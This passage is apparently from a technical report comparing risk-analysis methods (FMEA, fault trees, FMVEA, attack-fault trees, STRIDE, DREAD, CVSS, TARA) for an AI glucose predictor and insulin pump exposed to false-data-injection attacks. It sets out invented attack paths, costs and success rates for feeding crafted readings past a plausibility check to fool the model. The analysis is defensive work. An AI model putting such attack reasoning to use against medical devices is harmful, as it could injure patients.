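| Data integrity failures | 9 | 8 | 3 | 216 |

The last row is the closest to false data injection, since its causes include "undetected cyber manipulations". It ties for the highest severity and occurrence scores but still comes last, because Waseem and colleagues expected routine validation and real-time checks to catch the problem early. That may well be true of accidental damage, but an undetected manipulation has by definition got past those checks. If the row had the same detection score as data corruption, which received an 8, it would score 576 and come first.

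### What is wrong with multiplying the scores

The RPN is a questionable way to combine even good scores. The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. On the radiotherapy scale, going from occurrence 1 to occurrence 10 covers at least a 500-fold increase in frequency, and the same step for detection covers at least a 2,000-fold increase in the chance of missing the failure. Both steps multiply the RPN by ten. Mercolli and colleagues, who recommend FMEA, also ask whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful.

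Multiplication also produces many ties, because the 1,000 possible combinations of three scores give only 120 different products. Quality Digest (2020) gives an example from manufacturing in which two failures both come to 240, one with S = 10, O = 8 and D = 3, and the other with S = 3, O = 8 and D = 10. The first will rarely get past inspection but can kill someone when it does, while the second will often reach customers and annoy them slightly.

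The car industry had known about the problem for some time. Under its older practice, engineers were supposed to pay attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. A 2008 manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, advised against using the RPN as the main measure of risk (AIAG, 2008). In 2019 the group and the German Association of the Automotive Industry published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with tables of *action priority* (AIAG, 2019). Engineers look up the combination of scores in a table instead of multiplying them. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International introduced the same method in its own FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021). Not all medical teams have followed, and Waseem and colleagues were still ranking risks by RPN in 2025.

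Action priority would separate the two failures in Quality Digest's example. It would also ease the problem with occurrence a little. The older occurrence ratings rested on failure probabilities, but the new process is qualitative, so an analyst with no data on attacks no longer has to invent a percentage.

Giving severity more weight does not fix the phone row's ranking. The row ranks last mainly because its severity is 2, so the extra weight will, if anything, push it further down. The mistake was scoring the leak as if nobody would use the data, and no formula applied afterwards can correct that.

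### How far the published criticism holds

Elnawawy and colleagues criticize FMEA for overlooking how a vulnerability spreads. In a table comparing several methods, they also credit it with considering potential damage and ease of detection, but not how easy a flaw is to exploit, how many users it affects or how easy it is to fix. They base this assessment on a general description of FMEA and do not present a worksheet for the glucose system.

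The complaint about spreading is the weakest part, given the worksheet's column for the effect on the system. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary of the joint car industry handbook, divides the work into seven steps:

1. planning,
2. analysing the structure,
3. analysing the functions,
4. analysing the failures,
5. rating the risks,
6. reducing them,
7. documenting the results.

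In the fourth step, the engineers set out a "failure chain", and the customer and supplier work together on the effects. The worksheet by Mercolli and colleagues contains such a chain. A faulty output is the effect in the rows about the model and a cause in the rows about the doctor's interpretation, where the effect is damage to the patient.

Analysing functions before failures also helps with attacks in which nothing breaks. One function of the glucose system is to give the model the value the sensor measured. The analyst can ask how that function could fail and add a fourth row to the worksheet: "App receives a believable reading that the sensor did not send." The cause is an attacker on the Bluetooth link, and the effect on the system is an insulin overdose. An FMEA can therefore describe false data injection, provided the analyst already knows the attack path.

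Ranking the new row is harder. If it has the same severity and detection scores as the misprediction row, 9 and 8, then an occurrence score of 1 gives it an RPN of 72, which puts it below sensor drift. An occurrence score of 2 gives 144 and puts it second, and a 4 gives 288 and puts it first. The company could therefore treat the attack as its third priority or its first depending on a three-point difference in a score for which there is no data. The older rule about severities of 9 and 10 would at least stop anyone from ignoring the attack.

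The stronger criticism is that FMEA gives the analyst little help in finding the path. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025), which uses FMEA as a source of knowledge about factory faults, describes it as "oriented toward comprehensive coverage rather than length of causal chains". This criticism applies to the glucose system, where the chain runs from a Bluetooth flaw through the app, the model and the pump to the patient. A team can list dozens of ways each part might fail without following one false reading through the whole chain.

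The failures an FMEA finds depend largely on who takes part. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, describe the method as time-consuming and heavily dependent on the experts' experience. They had physicists, engineers and software developers use four language models to look for new failure modes in the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool for planning radiotherapy. This suggests they did not expect the worksheet's columns alone to bring every failure to mind.

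FMEA can partly account for some of the missing factors in the comparison table. An analyst can consider how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw when choosing the occurrence score, although the score then mixes accidents with attacks. The handbook's sixth step covers fixing flaws by assigning responsibilities and deadlines for reducing each risk, but the maker of a glucose app can't set a deadline for a meter company with which it has no contract. The number of affected users has no score of its own, so a flaw in one of the nine compatible monitors looks the same as a flaw in all nine.

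The criticism therefore overstates the limits on what an FMEA can record, but it fairly describes what an analyst is likely to miss when working from a parts list and considering only accidents. Later variants of the method add rows for deliberate attacks, which solves part of the problem. The phone and the sensor are still in separate rows, however, and the analyst needs a way to record that an attacker who has both can do more than an attacker who has only one.

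## Building a fault tree and adding an attacker

A fault tree can connect flaws that an FMEA worksheet lists in separate rows, because the analyst starts with the harm and asks what has to happen together to cause it. Engineers call the event at the top of the tree the *top event*, which for the glucose system is "patient receives a dangerous insulin overdose". The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* says every box should state exactly what the fault is and when it counts as one, even if the wording gets long. A fuller wording of this top event would be "the patient receives insulin meant for high glucose while their glucose is below 70 mg/dL".

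### From the overdose back to its causes

The analyst works downwards one step at a time, looking only for the immediate causes of each event. Someone who jumps straight from the overdose to a hacked sensor will miss the causes in between, such as an app that calculates the wrong dose from a correct prediction. If any one of several causes is enough, the analyst joins them with an *OR gate*. If all of them have to occur, the analyst uses an *AND gate*. A small tree for the glucose system looks like this:

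- Patient receives a dangerous insulin overdose (OR)
  - Pump delivers more insulin than the app ordered
  - App orders too much insulin (OR)
    - App calculates the wrong dose from a correct prediction
    - Model predicts high glucose from true readings when glucose is low
    - False high reading reaches the model (AND)
      - App receives a false high reading
      - Plausibility check misses it

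The plausibility check is a part of the app that rejects readings that are impossible or that change too fast.

The tree has no box for what the model does with the false reading because the handbook's "No Miracles" rule tells the analyst to assume that a part works normally if doing so passes a fault along. The last branch can therefore end in an overdose even when the app, the model and the pump all work normally. This means the notation can express an accident in which no component fails, a case Li and colleagues had presented as a weakness of the method. The rule also requires the analyst to add an event that defeats any part that would normally stop the fault, which is why the plausibility check sits under an AND gate.

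The handbook's example of a pipe with two valves shows that the number of things that have to go wrong depends on what the parts do by default. Water reaches the far end by mistake only if the source releases it and both valves let it through, so three things have to go wrong. In the glucose system, the app, the model and the pump normally pass on what they receive, so once a false reading is past the plausibility check, nothing else in this tree has to go wrong.

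Another of the handbook's ground rules could exclude the attack from the analysis. Analysts often leave out faults in the wiring between components because these are usually much rarer than failures of the components themselves. An analyst who thinks of the Bluetooth link as a kind of wire would then leave out the attacker's entry point. The handbook advises checking whether each ground rule suits the problem, and this one doesn't suit a system that can be attacked through its Bluetooth link.

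The handbook rules out building the tree by stringing together rows from the FMEA. Doing so would save time, but the rows don't show how the causes relate to each other. The analyst can use the FMEA afterwards to check whether any causes are missing from the tree.

### Cut sets and their probabilities

A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of basic events that suffices to cause the top event. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, describes a standard way to find them. The analyst starts with the top event and keeps replacing each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an OR gate go on separate lines, and the inputs of an AND gate stay together on one line. The glucose tree gives four sets:

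- {pump delivers too much}
- {app calculates the wrong dose}
- {model errs on true readings}
- {false high reading, check misses it}

Three of these sets contain a single event, so an engineer would normally worry about them more than about the pair.

To put a probability on the pair, the analyst uses the formula for an AND gate:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A)

If the events are independent, A occurring doesn't change the probability of B, and the formula becomes Pr(A) × Pr(B). For an OR gate, the analyst adds the two probabilities and subtracts the probability that both events occur. When the events are rare, the subtracted term is so small that the sum alone is accurate enough.

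Suppose a patient's sensor has a 0.001 probability per year of producing a dangerously false high reading, and the check misses one such reading in 100. These figures, and the others for the glucose tree below, are illustrative. The probability of an overdose by this route is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or one patient in 100,000 each year.

### One attacker behind both events

Now suppose that an attacker falsifies the patient's readings, also with a probability of 0.001 a year, and that the false readings pass the check 80% of the time. The result is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, which is 80 times the earlier figure. The AND gate and the check are the same as before, but the two events are no longer independent, because the attacker designs the readings to pass the check, whereas accidental errors don't depend on how it works.

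Because Pr(B given A) can't exceed 1, the formula also means that an AND gate's output is never more likely than its least likely input. In both cases this upper limit is 0.001. Assuming independence gives a hundredth of the limit, and the attacker raises that to four fifths. An analyst who doesn't know how well the attacker knows the check could use the limit itself. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) develops a less crude version of this idea that lets the analyst enter ranges of probabilities and mark the dependence between two events as unknown. It cites earlier work on a standard textbook tree for a pressure tank, where assuming independence made failure look less likely than it was.

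The analyst can put the sensor fault and the attack in the same tree and add their contributions. The total depends heavily on how often attacks happen:

| Probability of an attack, per patient per year | Overdoses from attacks | Overdoses from sensor errors | Share from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000008 | 0.00001 | 7% |

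Engineers use shares like these to decide what to fix first. According to the handbook, events in a tree usually differ so much in importance that rough data are enough to rank them. Here, though, the ranking depends on the probability of an attack, which is unknown. The calculation is still useful because it gives the probability at which the two routes are equally likely, 1 in 80,000. The company only needs a defensible view on whether the actual probability is above or below that.

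The tree can also show how much the data leak on the phone helps an attacker, which the worksheet could not. If the 80% applies to an attacker who can read the patient's meals and doses, and an attacker without that information gets past the check only 20% of the time, fixing the phone's permissions would reduce the attack risk from 0.0008 to 0.0002. The analyst needs one branch for attackers who can read the phone and another for those who can't. Joining the leak and the false reading with an AND gate would be wrong because the leak helps the attacker but isn't necessary.

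Jahanian points out that two independent events almost never start at the same instant, so an AND gate means that one begins while the other is still going on. In his example, two faults that each occur once a century and last five hours overlap about once in nine million years. An attacker who can cause both faults can start them together. If the attacker did this once a century, the faults would overlap almost 90,000 times as often.

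### Why common-cause models don't supply the number

Reliability engineers have long known that failures are not always independent. They call two or more failures with a shared cause a *common-cause failure*. The handbook gives the example of three backup components that each fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing defect, that probability rises about 10,000-fold, to 1 in 100,000.

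That 1% is a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures whose cause disables the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta-factor model as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Values are typically about 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment and higher if the components share a design, an environment or a maintenance crew. The paper's most extreme scenario uses 50%. The 80% in the glucose example plays a similar role, as the chance that the second safeguard fails once the first has failed.

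An analyst who followed the handbook's rule of thumb might not add a common cause here. The rule is to add one wherever a system has identical active components that back each other up, such as two pumps of the same model. A glucose sensor and a plausibility check are very different, and accidents that affect both are probably rare. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), which deals with control systems in nuclear power plants, breaks a common-cause failure down into a cause and a *coupling factor*, meaning whatever allows the cause to reach several components. In the glucose system, the coupling factor is the attacker's knowledge of the check, which does not appear on any hardware diagram.

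The analyst can instead add the attacker to the tree as a basic event. The handbook recommends this for human errors that affect several components, and the analyst has to use the same name for the error everywhere it appears. Suppose an attacker can replace the reading and switch off the check. If the analyst names these events "reading replaced" and "check disabled", the software will treat them as independent and multiply two small probabilities. If the analyst uses the event "attacker controls the phone" in both places, the software reduces "attacker AND attacker" to "attacker", leaving a cut set with one member. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool with a similar feature, in which the analyst names a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and lists the faults it triggers. The tool treats all other faults as independent, so the analyst has to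 think of the connection first.

*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of methods, notes that existing fault tree software can still analyse a tree that mixes attacks and failures in this way, but that the analyst can no longer study how safety and security affect each other.

The analyst still needs a probability for the attacker. Data on common causes are scarce even for accidents. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that companies often record failures one component at a time, so they have plenty of data on how often each part fails but very little on how often several fail together. No attacks on glucose systems had been reported when Elnawawy and colleagues ran their simulation. Some methods estimate a beta factor by scoring design features known to prevent common causes, instead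 of counting failures. An analyst could try this with attacks, for example by scoring whether the check uses any data that the attacker can't alter. Somebody would still have to find out how much each feature reduces an attacker's chance of success.

The handbook has a precedent for leaving such events out. Its advice covers operators who forget a step, but analysts generally don't model operators who take a wrong action unprompted, because the list of possible wrong actions has no clear end and their probabilities are too hard to estimate. These reasons apply even more strongly to an attacker, who may look for exactly the actions the analyst left out.

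### A model has no single failure rate

The comparison table by Elnawawy and colleagues covers FMEA, DREAD, STRIDE and CVSS, but not fault trees. Microsoft developed DREAD and STRIDE to rate and classify threats to web applications, and CVSS is a common scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. Mitra and colleagues mention fault trees in their introduction but do not test them there. The case against fault trees therefore rests on the assumptions behind the method, and independence is only one of these.

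The calculation also assumes that each component fails at a constant rate. If the rate is λ and the component runs for a time t, it fails with probability 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. This assumption suits a sensor that has passed its early tests and has not begun to wear out. A machine-learning model does not wear out, and whether it mispredicts depends on its input. The same input will usually give the same error every time.

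In the simulation by Elnawawy and colleagues, attacks on one patient with low glucose succeeded 72.4% of the time during fasting and 28.0% after a meal. Attacks on another patient succeeded every time in both states. The researchers suspect that some patients' longer histories produce a model that is harder to attack. If so, the success rates would also change whenever the company retrained the model.

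For accidental errors that occur at random times, an analyst can reasonably average these rates, weighting each by how often that type of input occurs. If the patient with the 72.4% and 28.0% rates spends a third of the day fasting, the average is about 43%. But an attacker can wait until the patient is fasting, when the rate is 72.4%, so for an attack it is safer to use the rate for the worst input that the attacker can produce.

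Adding a second model as a backup may not help much. Two copies of the same model will make the same mistake on the same false reading, so an AND gate between them offers no protection. A different model gives only partial protection because, as Mercolli and colleagues note, inputs designed to fool one model often fool others.

### A loop that unfolds over time

The glucose system also runs in a loop. The pump's dose changes the patient's glucose, the sensor measures the new level, and the model uses that reading and the record of the dose to make its next prediction. An analyst who traces an overdose back far enough arrives at an earlier dose from the same pump. A fault tree can't contain a loop like this, because an event would be one of its own causes. The handbook's solution is to cut the loop. The tree for one part includes the internal failures of the part that sends it a signal, but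 not failures that the first part caused.

This works well enough for a signal that is either there or missing. In the glucose system, however, the loop is also a safeguard. If the sensor gives one false high reading, a true reading five minutes later may correct the prediction before much insulin has gone in. An attacker has to keep the false readings going, and two hours of them means 24 in a row. A tree with a single box for "false high reading" doesn't show the safeguard or the repeated false readings needed to defeat it.

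The analyst could draw a separate box for each reading, but multiplying their probabilities would again assume independence. If the check missed each false reading independently 1% of the time, three in a row would get through once in a million. But an attacker who has found a rise gentle enough to pass once can probably keep using it.

*Dynamic fault trees* deal with some of this by adding gates for order and dependence. The output of a *priority AND* gate occurs only if the inputs occur in a set order, for example if the attacker gains access to the phone before altering the readings. With a *functional dependency* gate, one trigger event brings about several others, which suits an attacker who causes two faults at once. A *spare* gate represents a backup that takes over when the main part fails. (*Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) includes the same three gates in trees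 that combine component failures with the steps of an attack.)

These gates still handle only events that either happen or don't, but whether a dose is dangerous depends on quantities such as how much insulin is still active from the last dose, how recently the patient ate and how fast their glucose is falling. The analyst could divide each quantity into ranges and give every combination its own branch. With four ranges for each of these three quantities, a single reading would need 64 branches.

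### The clinician behind the AND gate

Mercolli and colleagues have published a fault tree for a medical process in which a learned model analyses scans. Its top event is that the patient gets the wrong treatment, and adversarial attacks appear low in the tree as one of several reasons for a faulty input. They present the example as generic and warn against reusing its scores in a real analysis.

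The fault tree gives Mercolli and colleagues a reason to lower the non-robust model's risk priority number, which was 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 in their FMEA. The model's faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the reviewing physicians also miss the error, so the two events meet at an AND gate. They conclude that a clinic could in principle put all its effort into making sure physicians catch every faulty output, and that the team could then lower the detection score in a second round of the FMEA. They don't give the new score, but if it fell from 10 to 2, for example, the risk priority number would drop to 48, although the model would be no better.

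The reasoning is sound as long as the gate describes something that really happens. The analyst needs the probability that a physician misses the error *given that the model is wrong*, and an attack can raise that probability just as it did for the plausibility check. The analyst needs evidence to estimate how often clinicians catch a model's errors, but can check some conditions without it.

One question is whether the reviewer sees anything the attacker has not altered. A radiologist who looks at a scan with changes too small to notice still sees the tumour and can correct the model. If malware has replaced the whole scan with someone else's, the radiologist and the model both have the wrong patient's scan. A doctor who opens the glucose app to check a strange prediction also sees the same false readings that produced it. A finger-prick test is a better safeguard. In the simulation by Elnawawy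 and colleagues, the attacker could read the finger-prick results that patients typed into the phone but could not change them. An AND gate for that test is justified if the patient takes one before each dose, but not if they take one only when they feel unwell.

The reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to stop the treatment. Mercolli and colleagues designed their process so that the model never acts directly on the patient, and note that the team would have to adapt the analysis if it did. They also advise against relying on a single barrier. If a glucose system's app only displays a dose, the patient has a chance to question it. If the pump acts on the prediction while the patient is asleep, nobody reviews the output, so the analyst has to remove the gate from the tree and leave the detection score at 10.

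## Extending tables and trees to cover attacks

Safety engineers have extended fault tree analysis and FMEA to cover attacks while keeping the tree and the table. The extensions make an attack easier to record and, in some cases, easier to notice, but they help much less with predicting what a learned model will do with false data. Security engineers also have their own methods for listing and rating threats, which a manufacturer can use alongside an FMEA.

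### Attack rows in the worksheet

In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues (2014) added attacks to the worksheet and called the result failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). In an attack row, a vulnerability replaces the cause, and a *threat mode*, the way someone exploits the vulnerability, replaces the failure mode. The analyst also names a *threat agent*, the attacker, because a vulnerability does no damage unless someone exploits it.

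The threat modes come from STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat:

- spoofing (posing as someone or something else),
- tampering with data,
- repudiation (denying an action afterwards),
- information disclosure,
- denial of service,
- elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

The analyst considers each of the six threat types for every part. A team that has to consider spoofing at the glucose sensor will probably add the row "App receives a believable reading that the sensor did not send", even though no part is broken.

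In place of an occurrence score, the analyst adds up four scores from 1 to 3. Two describe the attacker's motivation and capabilities. The other two describe how easily an attacker can reach the system and how common its technology is. The total, which Schmittner and colleagues call the attack probability, runs from 4 to 12. The false-reading row might look like this, with illustrative scores:

| Column | Entry |
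|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Flaw in the Bluetooth link between sensor and phone |
| Threat mode | Spoofing: attacker poses as the sensor |
| Threat effect | App receives false high readings |
| System status | Patient fasting, pump acting on the app's orders |
| System effect | Model predicts high glucose, patient receives an overdose |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| System | Reachability 3 + common technology 3 = 6 |
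| Threat agent | Determined but unskilled: motivation 3 + capabilities 1 = 4 |
| Attack probability | 6 + 4 = 10 |

The system status column is useful because the simulated attack on the glucose system worked better on fasting patients. Schmittner and colleagues' reachability score of 3 for a mobile phone connection is debatable. They reason that anyone can reach a wireless link, but a Bluetooth attacker has to be nearby.

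Adding the scores also lets a high score offset a low one. A determined attacker with no skill gets a 4, and so does an expert with only a passing interest. A device with no network connection and restricted technology still totals 8 if a highly capable attacker has made it the main target. In their worked example, Schmittner and colleagues gave the same total to an insider attacking the internal connection of an engine test stand.

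They acknowledge that they have not calibrated the total against failure probabilities, so an analyst cannot tell whether a 10 for the false reading is more or less urgent than an occurrence score of 4 for sensor drift. They looked for data on attack frequency and found an experiment by the security company Trend Micro, in which decoy industrial systems attracted 39 attacks in 28 days. They advise against using such figures as valid numbers in a calculation, and data from a decoy waterworks would be of little use for estimating attacks on glucose sensors anyway.

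FMVEA doesn't fix the phone row either. In the test stand example, an attacker can intercept login details. Schmittner and colleagues rate the severity "insignificant", though they note that this could be the first step of a further attack. An analyst who followed this example would give the leak of meal and dose data the same rating. Schmittner and colleagues warn that a table of single causes can miss multi-stage attacks.

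More recently, *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework* (Armato, Khatun and Fischer, 2026) combined failures and threats in one table for automotive chips and added factors that quantify the correlation between the two. This addresses the separation between safety and security rows. The method would be harder to apply to a learned component, because engineers usually know how hardware fails but not every way a trained model can go wrong. In the FMVEA row above, the model is one box, so the analyst needs another method, such as simulation, to find out that false high readings lead to a high prediction.

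### Ways a learned component can be dangerous

Catalogues of failure modes for machine learning give the analyst more to write in the model's row than "wrong prediction". Some separate deliberate failures from accidental ones and record whether each attack compromises the model's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers could have expected them from earlier testing. This gives four *hazard contribution modes*, which they illustrate with cars and a drone:

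- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping model correctly measures the distance to a lane marking that is no longer valid, and the car leaves its lane.
- **Expected with error.** Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** A drone banks left to avoid a head-on collision, which earned it the best reward in training, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right.
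- **Unexpected with error.** A model misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

Accurate but dangerous outputs are the most useful addition, because an analyst looking for failures would pass over them. The glucose model that Elnawawy and colleagues attacked had a typical error of about 18 mg/dL when predicting 30 minutes ahead. If a patient's glucose is heading for 65 mg/dL and the model predicts 83, the error is typical. But 65 is low and 83 is normal, so the system may fail to withhold insulin.

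To catch such cases, the analyst needs a safety threshold for the model's output, such as giving no extra insulin when the prediction is below 100. Smith and colleagues assume that engineers can derive this threshold from the safety limits of the whole system, but do not explain how.

They classify deliberately altered inputs under "expected with error". That fits the glucose attack if the analyst compares the prediction with the patient's true glucose. If the true figure is 65 and the model predicts 195 after two hours of false readings, the prediction is 130 too high. But judged against the readings the model received, the prediction may be very good.

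Smith and colleagues suggest reducing errors partly through better training data, but this cannot help much if the false readings look like those of a patient whose glucose is actually high. Their suggestions for handling unexpected outputs are more promising. The company could monitor the model while it runs, compare it with a different implementation, or disconnect it when its output crosses the threshold. The comparison helps only if the second implementation uses data that the attacker has not altered.

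Smith and colleagues intend their categories for use alongside FMEA. The categories describe the model's output in more detail than an FMVEA row does, but they do not describe how the model produces it. They also do not cover interactions between components, so the analyst still has to trace the path from the Bluetooth link to the model.

### Attack trees and attack-fault trees

An *attack tree* looks like a fault tree, but its top event is the attacker's goal and its leaves are the steps the attacker takes. An *attack-fault tree*, which Li and colleagues credit to Kumar and Stoelinga, has both faults and attack steps as leaves. A sensor fault has a failure rate, while an attack step has a cost, a duration and a chance of success. The analyst can use the priority AND gate for steps that have to happen in order.

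In the overdose tree, the analyst can keep the AND gate above the false reading and the plausibility check for accidents, and add a branch for attacks:

- False high reading reaches the model (OR)
  - By accident (AND)
    - Sensor reads too high
    - Plausibility check misses it
  - By attack (OR)
    - Without the phone's data (in order)
      - Attacker gets within Bluetooth range
      - Attacker breaks into the link
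      - Guessed readings pass the check
    - With the phone's data (in order)
      - Attacker reads meals and doses on the phone
      - Attacker gets within Bluetooth range
      - Attacker breaks into the link
      - Tailored readings pass the check

The analyst then gives each attack step its three values. These are invented:

| Step | Cost | Days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the phone's data | $1,500 | 10 | 60% |
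| Get within range | $200 | 1 | 90% |
| Break into the link | $2,000 | 5 | 50% |
| Pass the check with guessed readings | $0 | 0 | 20% |
| Pass the check with tailored readings | $0 | 0 | 80% |

When an attacker must carry out steps in order, their costs and times add up. The overall probability of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the attacker can do several steps at once, the longest one determines the time they take. At an OR gate, the attacker chooses a branch based on their priorities.

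Without the phone's data, the attack costs $2,200, takes six days and succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9% of the time. With the data, it costs $3,700, takes 16 days and succeeds 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 21.6% of the time. A solver, which is software that does these calculations for the whole tree, would return the first attack as the cheapest and fastest and the second as the most likely to succeed. With these numbers, the attacker's best chance of success drops from 21.6% to 9% if the company closes the phone leak.

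An attacker who first tries to get into the phone, and guesses the readings if that fails, has a 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 25.2% chance of success. An analyst who treated the two branches as independent would get 28.7%, which is too high because both branches include getting within range and breaking into the link.

Real trees are larger, and their steps take an uncertain amount of time. Kumar and Stoelinga therefore combine their trees with stochastic model checking, in which software analyses a model of random events to estimate, for instance, how likely the top event is to occur within a year.

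All these percentages apply only once somebody decides to attack. At a 25.2% chance of success, attacks would cause as many overdoses as sensor errors if one patient in 25,200 faced an attempt each year, rather than the earlier figure of one in 80,000. The costs and times help the company judge whether attacks are that common. It can ask who would spend 16 days and $3,700 to harm one patient, and whether a cheaper tool would change the answer.

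The tree also leaves out the model's response, since it counts every false reading that passes the check as a success. The analyst could add a leaf for that response. Simulated success rates for patients with low glucose range from 28% to 100%, and multiplying by them would change the 25.2% to between 7% and 25%.

An analyst also has to think of an attack before drawing it, unless software helps search for attacks. Li and colleagues describe work by Karray and others, who built a formal model of a vehicle's architecture, generated attacks from it and converted them into attack trees.

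### STRIDE, DREAD and CVSS

Elnawawy and colleagues object that STRIDE does not account for attackers who exploit peripheral devices. They add that STRIDE groups every way of altering the model's inputs under "tampering", without specifying how the attacker did it.

The first objection is weak. Engineers normally apply STRIDE to a *data-flow diagram*, which shows where data comes from, what processes it and where it goes. The analyst considers all six threats for each component in the diagram, so STRIDE misses a peripheral such as the glucose sensor, the phone or the router only if the analyst leaves it out.

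The second objection is fair, but an attack tree can supply the missing detail. "Tampering with glucose readings" becomes the tree's goal, and the Bluetooth flaw and a flaw in the sensor's firmware become two ways to reach it. A harder problem is that data-flow diagrams describe data only by labels. An arrow marked "glucose reading" doesn't show which values are believable or how the model reacts to them, so the model again appears as a single box.

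Analysts use DREAD to rate threats they have already found. Its five factors are damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Elnawawy and colleagues object that it does not explain how a flaw in one device endangers the whole system. They also argue that an analyst using it cannot properly distinguish an attacker who reads the phone's data from one who changes it.

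A useful DREAD damage score requires a specific description of the attack. "Attacker compromises the phone" is too vague, but "Attacker reads the phone's data and uses it to falsify glucose readings" should score near the top of the scale. DREAD doesn't help the analyst notice that those two steps belong together, however, so the objection about the whole system still largely applies. Li and colleagues report a similar finding from researchers who applied STRIDE and DREAD to cloud-connected self-driving cars and concluded that current techniques often overlook the relationships between components.

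In the comparison table by Elnawawy and colleagues, DREAD includes four of the five factors they look for, more than any other method. One of the four is doubtful. They want a measure of how easily a vulnerability can be detected because they assume easier detection lowers risk, but discoverability in DREAD usually means how easily an attacker can find the flaw, so easier discovery raises the risk score.

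CVSS, the severity scale for vulnerabilities, has a different weakness, according to Elnawawy and colleagues. A flaw that makes a system unavailable gets the same rating in a glucose system as in a web application, even though a web user loses some time or money while a patient may suffer irreversible harm. This criticism applies to the base score, which describes the flaw itself. The analyst can use CVSS's environmental metrics to adjust the score for the setting, for example by giving availability more weight in a device that controls insulin.

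Elnawawy and colleagues also complain that analysts set these priorities inconsistently. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has written a rubric for medical devices to help with this. The analyst sets each value by answering a series of questions about the device and its clinical use, so two analysts are more likely to agree.

Neither the environmental metrics nor the rubric accounts for combined flaws, because each CVSS score describes one vulnerability. The phone's flaw only lets an attacker read data, so its score will probably be low even if the sensor's is high. To judge the clinical impact, the analyst also has to know how a false reading affects the dose, which neither score shows.

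### A car industry method in the operating room

Carmakers combine several of these steps in a *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA). They still use FMEA and fault trees as well, and VDA (2025), a guide from the German Association of the Automotive Industry, has separate chapters on all three. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* (Puder, Henle and Sax, 2023) applies HEAVENS 2.0, a car industry version of TARA, to an operating table with motorised joints.

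The table sends its position to other equipment, including an angiography system, which is a large C-shaped X-ray machine that moves around the patient. If the table reports the wrong height, the X-ray machine can hit the table or the patient. As in the glucose attack, this can happen because one device acts on false data from another.

Puder and colleagues collected past incidents involving hospital equipment and derived six sources of threat from them, including a connection to an already compromised device. They then drew a data-flow diagram of the table, applied STRIDE to each element and built an attack tree with eight attack paths for "incorrect position communicated".

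They scored each path from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy) on four factors: expertise required, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. With equal weights, the attack feasibility is the sum of the scores divided by the maximum of 12. The first path, in which the attacker connects to the table's internal network, scored 2, 1, 0 and 2, so its feasibility is 5/12, or 42%, which they class as low. Two other paths scored 10/12, or 83%.

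The first path scored 0 for opportunity because hardly anyone except clinical staff can get into an operating room. A patient's home is less protected, and if the attacker could wait outside it, an opportunity score of 2 would raise the same path to 7/12, or 58%. As with FMVEA, adding the scores has drawbacks, since a path with almost no opportunity still gets 42%.

Puder and colleagues combined the feasibility of the easiest path with the severity of the impact to get a risk value. Their three threat scenarios had medium, high and high feasibility, but all three had a risk value of 5 and would need the strictest class of medical software development. The company therefore couldn't use the risk values to decide which to fix first.

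In a TARA, the analyst next decides whether to avoid, reduce, share, transfer or accept each risk. Elnawawy and colleagues found that none of the methods they compared included ease of mitigation. Their comparison did not cover TARA.

The study shows that a TARA can cover connected devices, but the operating table had no learned component, so the study does not show that a TARA can represent a model's behaviour. Puder and colleagues also note that the analyst must know which devices will connect and what they will use the data for, which partly conflicts with the aim of letting hospitals plug in any compatible device.

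They used the same data-flow diagram for a software FMEA, which led to a safeguard against both failures and attacks. A checksum, a number sent with the data to reveal corruption, catches a position that changes on the way but not one that the software misread before sending. A plausibility check can catch both, because the reported position must change while the motors are moving. The glucose app could similarly flag readings that climb steeply when the patient has not eaten and has recently had a large dose of insulin. Glucose can rise for other reasons, such as illness or stress, so this check would raise more false alarms than the one on the table.

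## Analysing control actions with STPA-Sec

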